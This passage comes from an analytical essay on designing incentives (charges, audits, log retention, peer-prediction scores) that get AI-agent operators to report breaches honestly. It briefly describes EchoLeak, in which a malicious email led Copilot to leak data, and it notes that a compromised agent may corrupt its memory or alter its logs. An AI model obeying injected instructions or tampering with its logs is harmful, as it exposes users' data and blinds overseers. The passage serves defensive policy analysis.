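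Neither model covers whether the shared information is true. Gordon and colleagues note that research on trade associations has mostly assumed honesty too. They cite an exception, a 1993 paper by Amir Ziv in which firms understate their production costs so that competitors will leave them more of the market. Ziv derives a fee that makes honesty worthwhile because it falls as reported costs rise.

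Gordon and colleagues suggest another payment to deal with free riding. If B has a breach, the exchange charges A for B's actual loss. A also receives a fixed subsidy equal to the loss B could expect if everyone shared fully and spent the ideal amount. A then bears the full consequences of withholding information, and its charges and subsidy cancel out on average if everyone does share and spend that way. Because the charge depends on B's actual loss, nobody has to predict that loss to make A share. But the exchange must be able to verify the loss, and to set the subsidy it must know how likely each member is to have a breach and how much the breach would cost. Gordon and colleagues assume that the exchange and every member know all this, which in the operators' case would include d.

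### Rules that work whatever operators believe

Robust mechanism design responds to Wilson's criticism by looking for rules that work under a wide range of beliefs. *Robust mechanism design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) shows that in two important cases this is equivalent to ex post implementation, where no participant would regret telling the truth after learning everyone else's type, as long as the others were truthful too. In the first case, the designer wants a single definite outcome for each combination of types. In the second, participants value money in the same way whatever else happens, and nothing limits the payments between them and the designer. If each participant's payoff depends only on its own type, ex post implementation is the same as making honesty a dominant strategy.

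The equivalence can fail when payments have to balance, so an industry exchange that pays out exactly what it collects from members may have to look beyond ex post rules. If operator A's payoff also depends on whether operator B has had a breach, an ex post rule protects A only if B is honest.

A rule that works for all three kinds of operator can also be expensive. If all reports are public, the authority has to pay 1.5 for every report or raise p to 1/3. If the authority doesn't know any upper limit on d, no detection probability below 1 is guaranteed to be enough.

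An authority that can keep reports confidential has a cheaper option. Suppose it lets operators choose between a public report with a charge of 1.5 and a confidential one with a charge of 3, which equals ps. If confidential reports never leak, a breached operator faces these expected losses:

| Disclosure cost | Conceal | Report publicly | Report in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.125 | 2 | 3 |
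| 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 3 |

Every operator reports, and those that care least about publicity choose to report publicly. The authority doesn't need to know any operator's d or how d varies, because an operator loses at least 3 by concealing a breach, whatever its d. The rule still works if some confidential reports leak, as long as the chance of a leak is no higher than p, the chance that an operator is exposed if it stays silent.

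Operators have reason to doubt that the authority will keep their reports confidential. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that in 2003 a security company, Next Generation Software Services, cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre. The company claimed that CERT had passed its vulnerability reports to third parties, including potential competitors. The scheme also depends on what operators believe about p, the chance of detection. An operator with d = 6 that put p at 0.1 would expect to lose only 1.8 by concealing, so it would reject both options. With confidentiality, the authority does not need to know d, but it still has to convince operators that it will find breaches.

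Some 2026 work extends this approach to participants that affect one another and to AI. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (2026) examines when an efficient mechanism can be robust on a network. It also considers a weaker kind of robustness that requires only that one participant be connected to all the others. If every operator's agents use one company's tools, that company might be such a participant.

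Singh and colleagues avoid the need for a prior, an estimate of how common each kind of AI provider is, by imposing conditions that must hold for every possible provider. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence whose value depends on its test results. No licence may let a provider that fails the requirement expect to recover the fee, and every provider that meets the requirement must be able to find a profitable licence. When a mixture of failing models could pass, the regulator can exclude every such mixture, but this also shuts out some providers that comply.

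In Bergemann, Koh and Morris's framework for AI agents and Tian's extension of it, the agent's beliefs are instead part of its private type, so the designer doesn't have to know them. The designer still needs some way to choose among the mechanisms that keep agents honest. To find the best contract, Tian narrows the agent's private information to a single number that changes over time, and the best contract depends on how strongly the number's present value affects its later values. For an operator, that number might be d, and an authority would have little data for estimating how d changes.

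### Several authorities at once

The authority may not control everything an operator loses by reporting. An operator answers to regulators, insurers, customers and courts, and several laws can apply to one incident. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* describes how US companies that have had a breach notify different groups for different reasons. They tell the police in the hope of catching the attackers and recovering losses, other companies to improve security, and customers so that they can watch for fraud. Companies with publicly traded shares must also disclose information that could affect investors' decisions.

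When several bodies each set their own charge, the total can easily be too high. Suppose the three kinds of operator are equally common, all reports are public, and whoever imposes a charge keeps it, while fines for concealment go to the treasury. A single authority would charge 1.5, and two-thirds of breached operators would report, bringing in an average of 1 per breach. A charge of 2.625 would bring in 0.875, because only a third would report.

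Suppose a regulator and an insurer each charge 0.75, for the same total of 1.5. Each collects an average of 0.5 per breach. If the insurer raises its charge to 1.875, the total becomes 2.625 and only a third of breached operators report. The insurer's average rises to 0.625, while the regulator's falls to 0.25. The regulator can't win back the lost reports by lowering its charge, because even at zero the total would be 1.875. Half of the reports are lost because the insurer didn't count the regulator's loss when it raised its charge.

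Competition among rule-makers also undermines the revelation principle. In a direct mechanism, A reports only its type, but by the time A responds to the regulator, it also knows what terms its insurer has offered. The regulator may be able to use that information, but a direct mechanism does not collect it.

Suppose everyone already knows about A's breach, so A has no private type left to report. The regulator can publish A's technical findings or seal them, and prefers to publish them to warn B. Sealing them would cost A 1 in legal fees. The insurer can raise A's premium by 0.5 or by 3, but only if the findings are published. The regulator and the insurer announce their rules at the same time.

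| Regulator's rule | If the insurer asks for 0.5 | If the insurer asks for 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always publish | Findings published, insurer gets 0.5 | Findings published, insurer gets 3 |
| Let A choose | Findings published, insurer gets 0.5 | Findings sealed, insurer gets 0 |

Since A has only one possible type, a direct mechanism can only prescribe a single treatment. The regulator will always publish, so the insurer asks for 3. If the regulator lets A choose, A will agree to publication when the insurer asks for 0.5 but pay to seal the findings when it asks for 3. The insurer therefore asks for 0.5. The findings are still published, but the unused option to seal them saves A 2.5. No pair of direct mechanisms can produce this outcome in equilibrium.

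*The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games* (Martimort and Stole, 2001) shows that the revelation principle cannot be used to study games in which several designers deal with the same agent. It offers a "delegation principle" instead, under which designers let the agent choose from a menu of options, as the regulator does in the second row. *Common Agency and the Revelation Principle* (Peters, 1999) proves that when several designers deal with a single privately informed agent, menus can reproduce the equilibrium outcomes of any other set of mechanisms. Authorities dealing with A alone could therefore limit their search to menus.

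The problem is harder when operators face more than one rule-maker. *Competing Mechanisms, Exclusive Clauses and the Revelation Principle* (Attar, Campioni and Piaser, 2011) considers participants who can each deal with at most one rule-maker. The traditional revelation principle holds in that setting if there is only one participant, but with several, a search limited to truthful direct mechanisms can miss some outcomes. Operators can rarely deal with just one rule-maker, because they remain subject to the regulator whichever insurer they choose.

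Epstein and Peters (1996), in *A Revelation Principle for Competing Mechanisms*, restore a version of the principle by constructing a set of mechanisms broad enough to contain any set a theorist might consider, including rules that depend on competitors' rules. *Private disclosures*, which supersedes the paper on rule-makers who tell different participants different things, establishes another version for that setting. Both results are more useful to theorists than to regulators, who would have to consider rules far more complicated than a list of charges. More simply, the authorities could share one reporting desk and agree on one total charge. This would restore the single mediator in the original proof only if insurers and courts also agreed not to add to the total.

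## The objection that operators can choose not to detect breaches

Even a single trusted authority with a well-chosen charge learns only about the breaches that operators have found. Operator A found its intrusion only because it paid to keep logs and have someone read them. If A stops looking, it can truthfully tell the authority that it knows of no breach.

### When firms miss their own breaches

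*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016) models a law of the kind the EU was then preparing. Under it, firms must report breaches to an authority, which audits them and advises other firms.

The model has a regulator and two identical firms, which can stand for A and B. If A spends x on security, an attack on it succeeds with probability P(x) = 20^(−x), so an attack on a firm that spends nothing always succeeds. B spends y. Breaches can also spread, so A's total chance of a breach is

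1 − (1 − P(x))(1 − γP(y)),

where γ measures how easily a breach at B reaches A, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). A breach costs a firm 1 directly. The firm overlooks it with probability ε, which Laube and Böhme set at 0.2 because, in one evaluation, even the best intrusion detection systems caught only about 80% of attacks.

A firm that notices a breach decides whether to report it. Reporting imposes a disclosure cost d on the firm and lets the authority give advice that reduces γ. The advice helps only the other firm, so neither reports without pressure. The regulator therefore audits firms at random and imposes a penalty s for any unreported breach. Audits find every breach in the firms they examine.

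Firms report what they notice if the audit rate is at least d/(s + d), the same minimum as in the earlier calculation with free reporting. If the disclosure cost, the direct cost and the penalty are equal, the regulator has to audit half of all firms. Laube and Böhme point out that Germany had 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so the regulator would have to carry out 40,000 audits in every reporting period.

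A bigger problem is that auditors can't tell whether a firm concealed a breach or never noticed it. Laube and Böhme call the second case "benign nescience", and the penalty is the same for both. As more operators report the breaches they notice, a larger share of the penalties falls on operators that concealed nothing. Take 1,000 operators again, 200 of them with breaches, and suppose each overlooks its breach with probability 0.2. With d = 2 and s = 12, the authority audits one silent operator in seven. The 160 operators that noticed their breaches report them, and 120 audits of the rest find about six of the 40 overlooked ones. Those six operators each pay 12, though they concealed nothing. This weakens Kaplow and Shavell's case for the largest possible penalty, because operators that honestly missed their breaches have to pay it.

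Laube and Böhme judge the law by the firms' total expected costs. The following figures come from their formulas, with a disclosure cost of 0.2, a penalty of 1, an audit rate of one in six and advice that reduces γ by 16%.

| | Chance of a breach | Expected cost per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches seldom spread (γ = 0.3), no law | 45% | 0.77 |
| Breaches seldom spread, with the law | 35% | 0.83 |
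| Breaches often spread (γ = 0.8), no law | 100% | 1.00 |
| Breaches often spread, with the law | 53% | 0.96 |

In the first pair of rows, the law makes both firms safer but costs them more than it saves. In the second pair, firms without the law spend nothing on security, because a breach at the other firm would probably spread to them anyway. The law makes a breach more expensive, so they start to spend. Laube and Böhme conclude that these laws make the most sense when breaches spread easily, disclosure costs are low, firms detect breaches well and the authority gives useful advice, though they note that there is no evidence yet on how useful the advice is. If the penalty or audit rate is too high, firms spend too much on security.

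Operators whose agents share data probably belong in the bottom half of the table. Even in the top half, the result depends on what counts as a cost. The total includes penalties, although the treasury receives them, and leaves out the cost of the audits. Removing the penalties lowers the total only from 0.83 to 0.81, but removing the disclosure cost as well lowers it to 0.75, and the law then does better. Some customers who leave A will presumably go to a competitor, so part of A's disclosure cost is not a loss to society.

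### Too much detection or too little

That model assumes a fixed chance of overlooking a breach. The companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), lets firms divide their spending between detecting breaches and preventing them. Firms subject to the law spend too much on detection and too little on prevention, although some enforcement practices may shift their priorities towards prevention.

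In the first model, firms may spend too much on detection, which is the opposite of wilful ignorance. An audit finds a breach whether or not the firm has noticed it, and the penalty is the same either way. At any audit rate above the minimum, a firm therefore expects to lose more from a breach it misses than from one it reports, so it has a reason to pay for detection.

An operator has a reason not to look for a breach when looking makes it easier for others to find. An internal investigation produces emails and reports, and employees who know about a breach may talk. Let p₁ be the chance that an audit or outsider finds an unreported breach that A has found, and p₀ the chance if A hasn't found it. Suppose p₁ = 0.25 and p₀ = 0.1, with d = 2, s = 12 and no reporting charge. A has a breach in one period out of five. Searching costs 0.1 per period and lets A catch any breach early enough to avoid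 damage of 1.

| A's expected loss after a breach | If A searched | If A didn't search | Saved by searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Duty to report | 2 | 1 + 0.1 × 14 = 2.4 | 0.4 |

Without a duty to report, searching saves A an average of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 per period, which is more than the 0.1 it costs. With the duty, searching saves only 0.08, so A stops searching. A would report any breach it found, because concealing a known breach costs 3.5 on average. The rules therefore pass the test for honest reporting, but the authority receives no reports and A no longer repairs its breaches early.

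A only slightly prefers not to search, so a penalty of 13 or a payment of 0.1 per report would be enough to make it search again. But if the authority thinks it unfair to penalize operators that didn't know about a breach and exempts them, the exemption also covers operators that deliberately avoided finding out. A's expected loss without searching then falls back to 1.2, less than the 2 it would lose by finding and reporting a breach, so it wouldn't search even if searching were free.

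### Tests whose results must be disclosed

Economists first studied this problem in sellers who can test their own products. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, published as an article in 1985, considered tests that cost nothing. If sellers may keep the results to themselves, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, because it could have tested for free, and unravelling follows. If the law requires disclosure and sellers obey, silence can only mean that the seller hasn't tested, so it can remain ignorant without arousing suspicion.

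*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that testing is costly and that buyers don't know how much it costs each firm. When disclosure is voluntary, a silent firm may not have tested, so buyers can't be sure it is hiding a bad result, and unravelling stops early. Firms test more under voluntary disclosure, because a test is worth more to a firm that can hide a bad result. Mandatory disclosure reveals more of what firms know but leads them to learn less, so either rule can be better for society. The choice of rule makes no difference if firms must compensate consumers for all harm, however careful the firms were. Compensation would help B less, because B needs a warning in time to cut the connection.

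More testing isn't always better, however. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. Buyers may need the freedom to keep silent, or they won't look for information that would be useful to society. An operator sells a service, but its incentive to search is more like that of Shavell's buyers. Finding a breach costs it d, while finding nothing earns it little, because a clean search is hard to prove to customers. Even for sellers, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal result if they already know more than buyers before they investigate, and that voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. An operator that suspects its agent is badly protected already knows more than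 its customers.

### Penalizing operators that don't look

Environmental regulators have faced the same difficulty. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the brewer Coors paid for a review of its Colorado operations and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions without the review.

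Pfaff and Sanchirico show that a fine based only on harm can't give a firm the right incentives both to investigate and to fix what it finds. Suppose a firm causes harm h, and the regulator's chance of discovering it is 30% if the firm has investigated and 15% if it hasn't. A fine of 3.3h makes the expected fine equal to the harm for a firm that has investigated, so the firm fixes whatever is worth fixing. But a firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only half as much, so it has too little incentive to investigate. The regulator can correct this by fining that firm 6.7h, so that both firms expect to pay h.

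The same logic applies to A. A penalty of 6 is enough to make A report a breach it knows about, but making A search requires a penalty of 13. An operator that didn't search should therefore face a larger penalty than one that knew about a breach and didn't report it, whereas criminal law usually punishes knowing violations more severely.

Regulators can rarely observe how hard a firm has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest three kinds of indirect evidence. One is how the violation came to light. In their example, a revealing document plays a part in 70% of discoveries at firms that investigated and 20% at firms that didn't. A fine of 4/3 of the harm with such a document, and eight times the harm without one, makes the expected fine equal to the harm for both kinds of firm. (The paper prints the smaller fine as one-third of the harm, but the sums work only with 4/3.) An authority could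 likewise reduce the penalty when auditors find a breach through A's own investigation file, though operators might respond by writing such files without investigating seriously.

Disclosure is another sign of effort because a firm can prove only what it has found, so a discount for disclosure also rewards investigation. But a firm might disclose minor problems to distract the regulator from serious ones. And since investigating isn't worthwhile for every firm, the regulator must actually carry out costly audits of those that stay silent.

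The last proposal, "inverse negligence", adds a fine for any harm the firm would have fixed if it had known. The regulator must therefore know what repairs cost. This requirement may be easier to meet for security breaches than for pollution, because almost any operator would shut out an intruder it knew about. All three schemes also require the regulator to estimate how much investigation raises the chance of discovery, which in A's case means estimating both p₀ and p₁.

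### Searching as a recommended action

Myerson's 1982 extension of the revelation principle to hidden actions covers A's search if the mediator treats searching as one of the actions it recommends. But an operator that searches learns something after it receives its recommendation, so one round of reports isn't quite enough. Tian's version of the principle covers this case because it allows for participants who keep learning.

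The principle therefore survives, but the authority has more constraints to satisfy. Suppose it recommends that A search and report whatever it finds. The earlier condition for reporting, with p₁ as the detection probability, still allows a charge of up to 1.5. But A must also be willing to search. Let m be the damage A avoids by finding a breach early, and w the cost of searching divided by the probability of a breach, here 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. A searches if

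r + d + w ≤ m + p₀(s + d).

With the figures above, this requires r to be −0.1 or less, so the authority has to pay for reports. If A's cost of searching is also private, A might exaggerate it to get a recommendation to search less, and then not search at all. The rules must make this double deviation unprofitable too.

If the authority can't meet the condition for searching, the theorem still holds. The mediator recommends that A not search. A obeys and honestly reports that it knows of no breach, which leaves B no safer than when A concealed what it knew.

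### What logs can show

Polinsky and Shavell observe that a duty to disclose would not harm testing if the government could regulate testing perfectly. In practice, regulators don't know enough to specify every useful test. For example, US rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. For AI agents, an obvious minimum is to require operators to keep records that someone could search later.

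*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed activity logs to trace the source of harm, and noted that investigators may have to combine the logs of several agents. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) say the logs should record every input and output of each component of an agent. These include users' prompts, outside material such as web pages, the model's written reasoning, its actions and the responses from its tools, all with timestamps and identifiers. Incident reports would contain redacted extracts, the exact model version and a description of the tools. Developers and the companies that deploy agents would keep the complete logs for investigators.

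EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let a malicious email extract confidential data without the user doing anything. Public advisories described the flaw but not why the agent complied. To find that out, investigators would need the email as the agent received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and its outputs.

Good logs improve reporting mainly by raising p₀. If outside auditors can search A's logs, they can find a breach that A never looked for, so not knowing about it protects A less. If p₀ rose to 0.25, the same as p₁, searching for breaches would save A an average of 0.5 per period, five times what the search costs. A would also once again accept a charge of up to 1.5.

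That works only if the logs still exist when the auditors arrive. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. If an audit is equally likely on any day in the year after a breach, the logs of the breach will still exist about one time in twelve if they are kept for 30 days, and about half the time if they are kept for six months.

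Drawing on input from 23 experts, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that the EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs. An attacker who gradually corrupts an agent's memory may go unnoticed for longer than that. The Act requires automatic logging but doesn't specify records of tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or tasks that one agent delegates to another. The logging rules are part of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

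Even complete logs only partly separate concealment from ignorance.

| What auditors find after an unreported breach | What it suggests about the operator |
|---|---|
| Traces of the breach, and an alert that staff opened | It probably knew |
| Traces of the breach, but no sign that anyone looked | It could have known |
| Complete logs with no trace of the breach | It could not have learned of the breach from its logs |
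| Missing or altered logs | Any of the above |

The first two rows differ only in what the staff did, and an agent's activity log doesn't record that. Auditors would also need the operator's own alerts and a record of who opened them. Ezell and colleagues don't include these in their list, which they designed to explain why incidents happen. The last row is ambiguous because an operator may delete logs to save storage or protect its users' privacy. Pustozerova and colleagues add that a compromised agent may alter the logs. Even copies held by an outside party would lack anything the agent had failed to record.

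An authority could require operators to run a specified search of their logs at fixed intervals and keep the results. It would then not have to prove what an operator knew. Auditors could check compliance even at operators with no breach, and penalize a missing search without waiting for harm. The search would be only as good as the available tools, and Pustozerova and colleagues list automatic detection of agent incidents among the unsolved research problems. They also warn that attackers who know how a reporting scheme works may design attacks it won't detect. If the specified search were published, attackers would know what to avoid, and an operator that ran it as required could still miss the breach.

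## The proposal to check each operator's report against the others'

A controls its own logs but not B's. If an attacker uses A's agent to reach data or tools that the two companies share, B's records may show some of that activity. These traces may be too faint to prove a breach at A, but they are still evidence of one, and an authority can use this link between B's records and breaches at A to deter A from lying.

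### Side bets on what B will report

The idea comes from Crémer and McLean's *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988), which describes how a seller can capture all of the buyers' gains in an auction. Each bidder faces a lottery that is in effect a side bet on the others' reports. The seller sets the odds so that, on average, honest bidders break even and liars lose.

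Suppose B finds traces in its logs 60% of the time when A has had a breach and 10% of the time when A hasn't, because of false alarms. B reports what it finds, and its report doesn't make A's breach public. Whenever A reports no breach, the authority pays A an amount x if B reports no traces and charges A 9x if B reports some. If A had no breach, it breaks even on average, because 0.9x − 0.1 × 9x = 0. If A is hiding a breach, it loses 5x on average, because 0.4x − 0.6 × 9x = −5x.

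At a detection probability of 0.1, A stayed silent even when reporting was free, because silence cost it $0.6 million less on average. A bet that costs a liar $0.6 million on average closes this gap. This requires x = 0.12, so A would either win $0.12 million or pay $1.08 million. Even that payment is much smaller than the $12 million fine that failed to make A report.

The bet also helps when the authority doesn't know an operator's disclosure cost, d. An operator with d = 6 needs a bet that costs a liar 4.2, with a worst payment of 7.56. That bet would also get operators with lower disclosure costs to report, so the authority needs only an upper limit on d. It still can't charge each operator the most that operator would pay, because two operators with the same breach but different values of d have the same expectations about B's logs. This is Neeman's objection to Crémer and McLean's method.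 *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) finds that the objection typically holds in a broad class of models.

With several grades of incident, the odds are harder to set. Suppose the chance that a moderate breach leaves traces at B is exactly halfway between the chances for a severe breach and for no breach. An operator with a moderate breach then expects to make the average of what the other two types would make on the same bet. If the bet breaks even for that operator, the other two types can't both lose money on it, so at least one of them could claim a moderate breach without expecting a loss.

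### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; journal version 2005) uses the same idea to get honest product reviews when nobody can check them against the truth. Each rater reports privately to a central body, which uses the report to forecast what another rater will say. It then pays the first rater according to the forecast's accuracy, using a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best average score when they state what they really believe. If the others are honest, a rater who lies makes the forecast worse and so lowers her own average payment.

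Paying raters simply for agreeing would not work. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Raters have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A rater who has a bad experience still thinks there is a 54% chance the next rater will have a good one, so she would call the product good if she were paid for agreement. An operator that notices something odd in a widely used tool is in a similar position, because most other operators probably noticed nothing.

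Miller and colleagues' method instead scores the forecast of the next rater's report. If a rater reports a good experience, the forecast probability that the next rater will also report a good one rises to 71%. If she reports a bad experience, it falls to 54%. One proper scoring rule pays her the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next rater's report. After a bad experience, she expects −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies.

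The score also rewards raters for gathering information, which matters for operators that would rather not find breaches. By the paper's formulas, a rater who doesn't try the product can expect at best −0.656, while one who tries it and reports honestly can expect −0.632. Because this difference is small, the authority would have to multiply the score by more than 4.1 to make searching the logs worthwhile for an operator, if the search costs 0.1 and is no more informative than trying the product. The operator's best and worst payments would then be about 3.7 apart.

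With at least three participants, an exchange can balance its budget by charging each one for another's payment, without giving anyone a reason to lie. It can't do this with only A and B. Miller and colleagues also warn about private information that the form doesn't cover. If A knows that B never reads its logs, A can deny a breach and expect to win the bet. They suggest asking for such information separately.

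The central body needs to know how likely each report is. Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", proposed in 2004, removes that requirement, although participants must still start from the same probabilities. Each participant gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each possible answer. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The rest rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the participants predicted, which encourages honest answers because people treat their own experience as evidence about everyone else's.

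Suppose an attack is equally likely to hit 40% of a large group of operators or only 10%. After a breach, an operator thinks the larger attack is 80% likely and predicts that 34% of operators have had breaches. An operator that has had no breach predicts 22%. If the others report honestly, each answer scores roughly as follows.

| Answer | If the attack hit 40% | If the attack hit 10% | Average expected by a breached operator |
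|---|---|---|---|
| "Breached" | 0.42 | −0.83 | 0.17 |
| "Clean" | −0.20 | 0.16 | −0.12 |

An operator that has been breached therefore does better by admitting it. Lehmann (2024) reviews methods of this kind and concludes that they need more empirical testing, and that testing is hard because most of them are too complex to explain easily to research subjects. Operators' lawyers may not trust these methods, which would be a serious problem because the methods work only if participants believe that honesty is in their interest.

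### Two agents and a quadratic score

Bergemann and colleagues include peer scoring in their framework for AI agents and give a small example. An unknown fact about the world is equally likely to be 1 or 0. If it is 1, both agents have type H. If it is 0, one agent has type H and the other type L, and each agent is equally likely to be the one with type H. An agent of type H therefore thinks the other is H with probability 2/3 and L with probability 1/3. An agent of type L is certain that the other is H.

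An agent's report determines which of these beliefs the designer attributes to it. The designer then scores that belief against the other agent's report, using the formula

score = 2 × (probability given to the other's actual report) − (sum of the squared probabilities).

For a report of H, the squares add up to 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. The score is 4/3 − 5/9 = 7/9 if the other agent also reports H, and 2/3 − 5/9 = 1/9 if it reports L. For a report of L, the squares add up to 1, so the score is 1 or −1.

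For operators, L means "we had a breach" and H means "we had no breach". If hiding a breach is worth 2 million dollars, the authority has to multiply the scores by at least 9.

| A's report | B's report | Score | Payment to A, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breach | No breach | 7/9 | 7 |
| No breach | Breach | 1/9 | 1 |
| Breach | No breach | 1 | 9 |
| Breach | Breach | −1 | −9 |

If B is honest and A has been breached, A scores 1 by admitting the breach and 7/9 by denying it, a difference of 2/9. If B is honest and A has not been breached, A scores an average of 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 by being honest and 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3 by inventing a breach, also a difference of 2/9. Multiplying the scores by nine raises the difference to 2, just enough to cancel the benefit of hiding a breach.

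This example suits operators less well than it appears to. It never has breaches at both companies, so B reports "no breach" whether or not a breached A confesses. A breached A confesses because of the difference between 9 and 7, which amounts to a bounty of 2 million. The only use of B's report is to stop clean operators from claiming the bounty.

The check works better when a breach at A leaves traces at B. A lie lowers an operator's expected score by the sum of the squared differences between its real beliefs and the ones its report implies. If B finds traces 60% of the time when A has been breached and 10% of the time when it hasn't, that sum is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so multiplying the score by 4 is enough to deter lying. Payments then run from about −2.5 to 3.9, and if A denies a breach, it loses on average because B's report will probably contradict it.

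### Companies with limited funds

Bergemann and colleagues prove that with at least two agents, a designer can get any feasible behaviour it wants by making the multiplier large enough, provided that agents of different types always hold different beliefs about the other agents. Their proof relies on rewards in AI training being free and unlimited, and it attaches an infinite penalty to any action the designer doesn't want. They present the result as a benchmark that shows why scoring agents against each other can work.

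In the two-operator example, an authority would pay honest operators an average of 6 each per period. It could recover this by charging every operator a flat fee of 6, which wouldn't affect their incentives, but an operator could then lose as much as 15. If no operator can lose more than 12, the fee can't exceed 3, and the scheme costs the authority an average of 3 per operator. In units of $1 million, that is $3 billion a period for 1,000 operators. The version based on traces is much cheaper. If one operator in five has a breach, a fee of about 3 covers the payments, and the most an operator can lose is 5.5.

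Weak traces make the scheme impractical. If a breach at A raised the chance of traces at B only from 10% to 11%, the multiplier would have to be 10,000, and a clean operator's payment could vary by $16 billion depending on what B reported. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites an earlier result by Robert that full extraction fails if bidders are risk-averse or their losses are limited. Both conditions probably apply to small operators.

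If a breach leaves no trace outside A, B's report provides no evidence of whether A is lying, and no multiplier helps. For example, an attacker who copies A's customer records without touching any shared system might leave B with nothing to report.

The authority must also know how often breaches leave traces. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer knows which beliefs go with each report. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from past ratings, but an authority would have few past breaches to learn from, and attackers change their methods. Suppose the authority sets the first bet, with payments of 0.12 and 1.08, assuming that breaches leave traces 60% of the time when the true figure is 20%. A liar then loses only 0.12 on average, so A conceals its breach.

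### Equilibria that tell the authority nothing

Like any truthful direct mechanism, the two-agent score can have other equilibria. Suppose that A always reports no breach and B always reports a breach, whatever their logs show. Considering only the score, neither gains by changing its report:

| Operator | Score for its usual report | Score if it switches |
|---|---|---|
| A, always "no breach" | 1/9 | −1 |
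| B, always "breach" | 1 | 7/9 |

The authority learns nothing from these reports. When both operators are honest, each averages 2/3. In this equilibrium, B averages more than that and A less. Their combined score is lower than under honesty, so they have no joint reason to choose this equilibrium, but neither can gain under the scoring rule by changing its reports alone.

An agreement between the operators to always report no breach is more worrying. With a multiplier of 9, each collects 7 in every period, for a total of 14. One of them has a breach in half of all periods, so honest reporting brings them 12 on average, less an average disclosure cost of 1, for a net of 11. Collusion earns them an extra 3 per period. A breached operator that broke the agreement would collect 9 and lose 2 from disclosure, leaving it with the same 7 it would get by colluding. With a multiplier of 10, it would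 gain about 0.2 by confessing, but the joint gain from collusion would also rise to about 3.2. If A and B can make side payments or expect to deal with each other for years, they can probably still keep the agreement.

Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, study participants who can make such agreements while deciding on a public good. They show that the designer need only consider mechanisms that give participants no reason to collude. When participants' types are positively correlated, the best of these mechanisms does not reach the efficient outcome that would be possible without collusion.

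In theory, if participants can't collude, even a tiny correlation gives a designer complete control, because the designer can multiply a tiny difference in beliefs by an enormous payment. That control disappears when the correlation is zero. Laffont and Martimort find that collusion removes this sudden jump, and that the outcome approaches full efficiency only as the correlation becomes almost perfect. Their result suggests that an authority should rely on peer scoring mainly for breaches that leave strong traces.

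Miller and colleagues recommend choosing each rater's partner at random after the reports are in, and calling in an outside expert when the pattern of ratings looks suspicious. They add that collusion can't make every rater better off when the payments between raters cancel out. But operators can all gain by hiding breaches together, even if the payments between them cancel out, because they avoid their disclosure costs.

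### Scoring many reports at once

Later designs deal with uninformative equilibria by asking participants about several similar tasks. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) calls a mechanism strongly truthful if two participants earn more on average when both are honest than under any other pair of strategies, except when both relabel their answers in the same way. Under a weaker property, informed truthfulness, other strategies can pay as much as honesty, but only if they use what participants have observed. Two operators that always filed the same report without reading their logs would therefore earn less than honest ones. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) applies the same definitions to tasks that differ from one another, as security incidents do.

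Yuqing Kong goes further, looking for mechanisms in which honest reporting earns a participant the most whatever the others do. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) describes an approach that pays each participant the mutual information between its reports and its partner's, which measures how much one set of reports reveals about the other. If A always reports no breach, its reports reveal nothing about B's and earn nothing. Her earlier paper, *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), notes that participants in such schemes don't have to start with the same probabilities.

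Operators could supply the necessary tasks by reporting weekly on each tool or data store they share. However, an operator that wants to hide one serious breach can lie about it and report honestly on everything else. A single lie among hundreds of accurate reports would probably change its payment very little, while hiding the breach could be worth millions.

### Peer scoring of language models

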